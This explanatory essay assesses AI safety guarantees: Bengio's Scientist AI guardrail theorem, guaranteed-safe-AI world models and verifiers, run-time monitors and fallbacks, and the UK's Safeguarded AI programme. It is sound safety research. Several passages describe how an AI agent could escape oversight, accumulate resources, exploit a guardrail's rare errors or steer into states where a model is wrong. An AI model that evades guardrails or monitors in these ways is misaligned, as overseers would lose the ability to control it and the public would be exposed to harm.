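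Here too, the accidents may not be independent, because one unforeseen event, such as a power failure, could make all 10,000 actions go wrong together. A low limit on each action's risk also doesn't guarantee a low total risk, as in the slot machine example. Bengio and colleagues therefore make a separate assumption that a guardrail using an exact posterior would keep the total increase in risk within the allowed amount. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers, but leave the details to future work.

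The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, misuse of a predictor that works as intended, or hazards that the data don't reveal. Bengio told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the guarantee applies to "challenging and harmful" goals, which a network with random weights could achieve only by incredible luck.

The theorem therefore doesn't cover disasters that require only one ordinary mistake, however many people they kill. For example, a guardrail that misjudges one request for instructions to make a virus could allow such a disaster without any coordination among its errors. The theorem fits best when harm requires a long series of approvals, as when an AI system gradually escapes human oversight or accumulates resources.

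### The posterior and the real world

A predictor counts as safe or dangerous according to the posterior, which may differ from the truth. In the waterworks example, suppose the chance of poisoning is 0.001 if the guardrail withholds its approval. A perfect predictor estimates that the new disinfectant raises the chance to 0.011, which multiplies the odds by about 11. If the guardrail permits anything below a factor of 20, it approves the change. But if the chemical does corrode the pipes, the odds actually rise a thousandfold. Half the cities that follow the predictor's advice will then poison their residents, even though the predictor has a training loss of zero and by definition isn't dangerous.

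The cautious rule from 2024 would have blocked this change. The 2026 guardrail relies on the posterior average over theories, with a safety margin for the network's errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't establish whether the posterior identifies the relevant hazards.

Of the kinds of error found in earlier domains, irreducible error does not create this gap, because a posterior that has identified the right theory gives the true chances. Learning error has two parts here. Too little data leaves the posterior far from the truth, as ninety years of monthly share returns may do, and imperfect training leaves the network far from the posterior. The theorem concerns only the network's distance from the posterior.

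Shift can also make the posterior misleading. In Poudel's example of two markets with identical calm records, the posterior odds between them stay equal to the prior odds, however much calm data the predictor gets. If the prior gives each market an even chance, the predictor will report great uncertainty and the guardrail can block risky actions. But with a prior that gives the dangerous market one chance in 10,000, the predictor will report with high confidence that those actions are safe. Bengio and colleagues try to limit this problem by assuming that the same causal mechanisms operate in the past and the future, and that the prior gives some weight to a correct model of the world. The first assumption doesn't help if the records don't show how a mechanism behaves in a crisis.

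Bengio and colleagues also say that their approach turns the problem of generalising from training to use into a problem of optimisation. The posterior has a definite answer even for a question unlike any in the data, so a network can in principle learn to give it. But nobody can calculate the exact posterior for most questions, so developers can't check the network's answers against it. The accuracy argument depends on large errors becoming rare, with enough training, among the questions that people ask in use. They acknowledge that some rare questions may still get overconfident answers, so Hubinger and colleagues' warning about unfamiliar inputs still applies to any network that people could actually train.

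If the network converged to the posterior, the argument would no longer depend on C_bad or R_shell. Bengio and colleagues offer this as a fallback for readers who doubt the bound. The fallback still requires the posterior to keep the total risk low, and it doesn't cover networks that are only partly trained.

### Objections and tests

A capable network might contain information about a danger that its answers don't reveal. Bengio responds that, with enough data and computing power, such a network might output "unknown" for a question it could answer, but its confident answers would be reliable. A guardrail can block the action when the output is "unknown", so withheld information reduces the system's usefulness more than its safety. For uncertain events such as future harm, users can ask whether the posterior probability lies within a certain range, which has a definite answer.

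When asked which part of the plan might be hardest, Bengio named the risk that the network's internal use of a statement drifts from its ordinary meaning. If "this will harm residents" came to mean "residents will complain", the guardrail would repeatedly make the same mistake. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a meaning would fit badly with paraphrases, translations and contradictory statements elsewhere in the data, so it would raise the loss. They treat this as an assumption that developers need to test.

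Bengio told 80,000 Hours that neural networks will always make mistakes, and that an agent trained separately from the guardrail by reinforcement learning might learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. An argument that harmful errors are unlikely to occur by chance would then give no protection, because the agent would select the rare cases in which the guardrail is wrong. Bengio's long-term plan is to train the agent and the guardrail as one network and to keep the agent away from questions on which the guardrail is unsure. The 2026 theorem covers only the predictor, so such an agent would need its own safety argument.

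*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an online critique of the plan, objects that a predictor, if asked how to cure cancer, might recommend building an agent to do it. The author also doubts that a system can learn causes without acting, since different causal models can fit the same correlations. Scientist AI's training data would include experiments that people have already done, which partly answers this objection. Fornasiere and colleagues say that where past experiments leave two theories equally plausible, the system would average over both and not try to find out more. That may be safe, but it supports the critic's prediction that rival systems which run their own experiments will learn faster.

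The same critique warns that training on human text brings back the danger of imitating human characters. Labelling the text as things people said is meant to prevent this, but the 2026 paper specifies what the labelling must achieve without providing a finished method, and it reports no experiments. The earlier slot machine experiment tested the earlier rules with exact posteriors, so it provides no evidence about a trained network's errors.

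Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the first real versions will probably not meet the theorem's conditions. LawZero may begin by fine-tuning existing language models, whereas the design in the paper starts from random weights. This matters because R_shell describes the networks at the start of training, when an existing language model may already have learned aims from human text. Researchers could still use an early version to test the assumption about coordinated errors. They could train several predictors from different starting weights, have each assess the same known hazards, and check whether they underestimate the same ones.

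## A safety argument that rests on a model of the world

Scientist AI would keep its knowledge of the world inside a neural network, where people can't easily inspect it. An early version of Bengio's plan belongs to a family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI, which rely on a mathematical model of the world and a proof that an AI system is safe within that model. Even a flawless proof applies to the real world only if the model is accurate in the situations the system encounters.

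### World model, specification and verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that AI systems able to cause great harm should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. Their proposal has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks that the system meets the specification within the world model, and ideally produces a proof that others can audit.

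Suppose an AI system operates the gates of a dam. Without a world model, a verifier could prove only facts about the system's outputs, for example that it never opens a gate more than halfway. To prove that a village downstream is unlikely to flood, the verifier needs a model of the river, the reservoir and the gates. The AI system can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the actions it proposes are carried out only if the verifier approves them.

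Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to predict what would happen after any output of the system, in enough detail to express the specification. It should cover every future effect that matters for safety and, where feasible, include more possibilities than can really occur. It must also represent how uncertain its parts are and where its assumptions hold. It need not be complete, so the model of the dam can omit the village's traffic.

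They rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough credence to models that people have proposed |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
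| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

A learned weather model such as GraphCast would be at level 1, no matter how accurate its forecasts are. Bengio's approach would be at level 2, or higher with additional checks. One system can combine levels, for example by using a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker model of the people around it.

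Verifiers are rated on a similar scale from 0 to 10. Level 1 is informal testing, and level 9 is a proven upper limit on the probability of failure. Dalrymple and colleagues want at least level 8, where the verifier can calculate how much it has left unchecked after a finite time.

### Stating what nobody can predict

A world model can give probabilities, a range of outcomes, or a set of probability distributions instead of predicting exactly what will happen.

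Suppose the reservoir holds 1,000 million litres and a storm is due tomorrow. The specification limits the chance of an overflow to one in 1,000. It also requires at least 800 million litres in storage for the dry season, so the system can leave at most 200 million litres of space for the storm. The space it needs depends on what the model states about the inflow:

| Tomorrow's inflow, in million litres | Space needed |
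|---|---|
| Exactly 100 | 100 |
| Normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 30 | 193 |
| The same, but with a mean anywhere from 95 to 105 | 198 |
| Anything from 0 to 250, with no probabilities | 250 |

The exact forecast of inflow will almost certainly be wrong, so a proof based on it is worthless. The normal distribution allows for chance variation. If the records are too short to determine its mean, the model can include a range of means, and the verifier then has to use the worst one. If the model gives only a range of inflows, the verifier has to show that the reservoir won't overflow at any of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this last way, because they doubt that anyone can model it both accurately and intelligibly.

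Wide ranges rule out useful actions. The range from 0 to 250 requires more space than the 200 million litres available, so no gate setting meets the specification and the verifier has to reject them all. If a self-driving car's model allows any pedestrian to step into the road at any moment, the car has to drive very slowly past every pavement. Irreducible error therefore leaves fewer actions that anyone can prove safe, but it doesn't make a proof false if the model represents it correctly. Learning error and shift error can make the stated probabilities or ranges wrong, and then the proof no longer applies.

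### How small errors add up

The total variation distance between two probability distributions, P and Q, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = the maximum of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A.

The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. If the true chance of rain is 0.4 and a model gives 0.3, the distance is 0.1.

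Suppose a system acts for T steps, and in every state it visits, the model's distribution for the next state is within d of the true one. A state here includes everything that affects what happens next. Then

|true chance of harm − model's chance of harm| ≤ T × d.

We can see why by imagining the model and the real world running side by side from the same state, with the AI system making the same choices in both. If their distributions over the next state are within d of each other, a single random draw can determine both next states so that they differ with probability at most d. In the rain example, the draw is a random number between 0 and 1. It rains in the model if the number is below 0.3 and in the world if the number is below 0.4, so the two differ only when the number falls between 0.3 and 0.4.

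Until the two runs separate, they are in the same state, so each step adds at most d to the chance that they have separated. After T steps, that chance is at most T × d. If they never separate, harm occurs in both or in neither, so the two chances of harm differ by at most T × d.

If d is one in a million and the system takes 100,000 steps, T × d is 0.1. A proof that the chance of harm is 0.001 within the model then guarantees only that the real chance is at most 0.101. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar formula. If a system provably meets its specification within a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, it should meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n, which is 0.905 for the same numbers.

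The bound doesn't require the errors to be independent. It grows only in proportion to T, even in a chaotic system where small errors double at regular intervals, because total variation counts any difference between states as a complete miss. If a model predicts a water level of exactly 20.01 metres and the level is 20.02, the distance is already 1, so exact predictions of physical quantities are useless here. If a model gives ranges instead, d can be the chance that the next state falls outside the range, and the same argument limits the added risk to T × d.

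The hard part is checking the condition on the states the system visits. Even if one state recurs exactly, it takes about 250 billion observations to distinguish a 50 percent chance from one that is a millionth higher. Ranges are easier to check. If three million observations all fall within the range, then by the 3/n rule we can be 95 percent confident that d is at most one in a million, but only on average over the mix of states tested.

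An average error over states is enough for the bound if each state is weighted by how often the new system visits it. If the states where the model is wrong are ten times as common in use as in the tests, the average error is ten times as large in use. The bound then rises from 0.1 to 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

An AI system may enter those states because the model is wrong about them. Suppose the dam's operators have always opened the gates early, so no record shows that the gates jam when the reservoir is nearly full. A system that searches for ways to store more water will find that, in the model, it is safe to open the gates at the last moment. Attackers also look for such gaps. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified computer systems that attackers broke into by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

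### Complexity, missing data and the lack of precedents

Critics say that the most serious dangers are too complex to model. They argue that to prove a new virus is harmless, scientists would have to simulate its effects on a whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

Defenders reply that proving a narrower claim is often enough. A DNA synthesis machine could be built to make only sequences on an approved list, and the proof would then be about the machine, not the human body. For sequences not on the list, a model could check whether they encode a virus with any protein that might let it enter a human cell, and reject every sequence for which this can't be ruled out. This would also block some useful gene therapies.

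The approved list is a good answer, though the experts who write it must still judge what is harmful. The protein check is weaker, because it is sound only if entering cells is the only way a sequence can do harm. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples also include medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate, and the objection still applies to these. Defenders concede that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for everything people might say.

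A related objection is that even a good model needs data about the present state of the world, which can be hard to collect. Mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. The reply is that a model can be accurate without being exact. To prove that a machine won't overheat, engineers need an upper limit on its temperature, not the position of every molecule. This reply is convincing for systems in which small disturbances die out, such as a room with a thermostat. Where small differences grow, a predicted range wide enough to be correct soon covers everything that normally happens. That range may still be enough for designing a dam to withstand the worst flood, but it is too wide for deciding how much water to release three weeks before a storm.

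Critics also point out that nobody has proved that a complex machine will behave safely in the physical world. Engineers formally verified software on the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, but their proof covered bugs in the code, not the descent. Dalrymple and colleagues cite robots with proven limits on the probability of a collision, and controllers that provably keep a machine within a safe region. These are precedents for guarantees within a model, but the machines are much simpler than the AI systems in question. The critics are therefore right that it has not yet been done, partly because proofs used to take a great deal of expert labour. AI is now reducing that labour, but it is less clear that it will equally reduce the work of finding out how gates jam or viruses spread.

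Dalrymple and colleagues also reply, more generally, that an AI system can threaten humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if this is possible, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. But an AI system may be able to predict the results of its own plan even if nobody can turn that knowledge into a model that people can audit. It can also choose a plan whose results are easy to predict, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might choose. Their stronger argument is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

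### Monitoring the model and falling back

A guarantee can be useful even if the model is sometimes wrong, as long as the system detects the error in time. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking the model's predictions against what happens while the AI system runs, and switching to a trustworthy backup when they disagree. In one such design, an advanced controller may act only if a simple, verified controller could still return the system to safety afterwards, and otherwise the simple controller takes over.

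The proof then has to cover only a few steps, which makes it much easier. But short proofs don't reduce the total risk unless the monitor also catches errors. With d at one in a million, each two-step guarantee allows an extra risk of two in a million, and 50,000 of them again add up to 0.1. If the monitor catches 99 percent of departures from the model early enough for the backup to prevent harm, the bound falls to 0.001.

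How quickly a monitor can find an error in the model depends on the kind of prediction the model makes. A single inflow of 260 million litres disproves a predicted range of 0 to 250 million litres, but wrong probabilities take longer to detect. Suppose the model assigns a gate a 0.1 percent chance of jamming each time it moves, when the true chance is 1 percent. Over 200 movements, the gate will jam about twice on average. Under the model, the probability of two or more jams is less than 2 percent, so the monitor has good reason to raise an alarm. This works well if a jam only means a repair, but if each jam floods the village, the village will already have flooded twice by then.

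The guarantee is conditional on the model, and the monitor checks that condition, so monitoring has a purpose even if the guarantee is real, contrary to what some critics say. But "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name for a system that needs a monitor. The system also needs a safe fallback. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off the controller of a moving car isn't safe, so the backup must be able to bring the car to a stop. If the system has released a new organism into the wild, there may be no safe fallback.

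### Engineers who don't trust learned models

*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a "dependability perspective", held by engineers who certify safety-critical systems, that developers must understand almost completely how a system works and what can go wrong. A self-driving car builds its model of the road with neural networks that interpret cameras and other sensors. Nobody can analyse these networks fully, and tests cover only a tiny fraction of possible scenes, so on this view no one can give strong assurance that the car's model is accurate.

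This is too strong as a claim about average accuracy, since tests can bound the error for the mix of scenes tested. But it is right for rare and unfamiliar scenes, where the T × d bound also requires accuracy. A proof about how the car brakes doesn't help if the car hasn't detected the child in the road. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) makes the same point about models written as verified programs. If the program reproduces the rules of the environment exactly, prediction adds no error, but errors remain in the specification and in perception.

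For the near term, Bloomfield and Rushby propose relying on a simpler model that engineers can assure. Automatic emergency braking, for example, needs only a basic sensor, such as radar, and the physics of a moving vehicle. Engineers can give strong assurance for it within narrow conditions, such as forward collisions on highways at less than 80 miles an hour. But it produces false alarms and intervenes harshly, and sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision.

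They would therefore put another learned system between the main one and the emergency brake. Suppose the main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The emergency system would detect an obstruction and brake hard. An intermediate system could have noticed an unidentified object earlier and changed lanes just in case. Nobody can fully assure this system either, but its purpose is only to make emergency braking less frequent.

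Such layers help less if they miss the same hazards, just as combining weather models helps less if the models make the same errors. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is hard to show how much a second system helps in any particular case.

In the longer term, they want perception systems that use their model to predict what the sensors will detect next. Each prediction error is evidence about the model's accuracy, and a large error prompts slower, more careful processing or a switch to another model. This builds run-time monitoring into perception, but the monitoring can't reveal an error about a situation the car hasn't yet encountered.

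Researchers at the University of York take a milder position. In *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) argues that better prediction is valuable but not enough to assure safety. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without showing how a particular car's risk would change if its view got worse, which is a causal question. Learned models also usually leave out the limits within which a system can operate safely. In *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy*, Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2026) propose stating these limits in a causal model that a computer can check. That would make the assumptions easier to audit, but someone would still have to find out whether the causal links are right.

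### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could work in important industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verifying "gatekeeper". In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced that nine teams would work on quantitative safety guarantees (*Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*).

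The programme has since moved away from the physical world. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ARIA had cancelled a planned project to train specialised AI for the work because general-purpose models were improving faster than expected. In 2026 ARIA also dropped its planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical processes, and chose to concentrate on cybersecurity. According to *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Nora Ammann, the new director, gives as another reason that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely (programme's revised plan, in *Safeguarded AI*, May 2026).

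ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware. It is also paying for tools to write and check world models, including models with unknown probabilities. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

The clearest working demonstrations are in software. An earlier American programme, HACMS, used verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system. According to Ammann, these components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. In 2026 a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in almost every computer, in the proof language Lean. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* reports that the team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data. This proof needs almost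 no world model, because the specification concerns only the data that go in and come out.

Applications outside software are less advanced. One of the original teams, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA says the team is now building and testing AI tools with industrial partners. A supply chain depends on factories, transport and demand as well as software, so a guarantee about one would test the world model in a way that the zlib proof does not.
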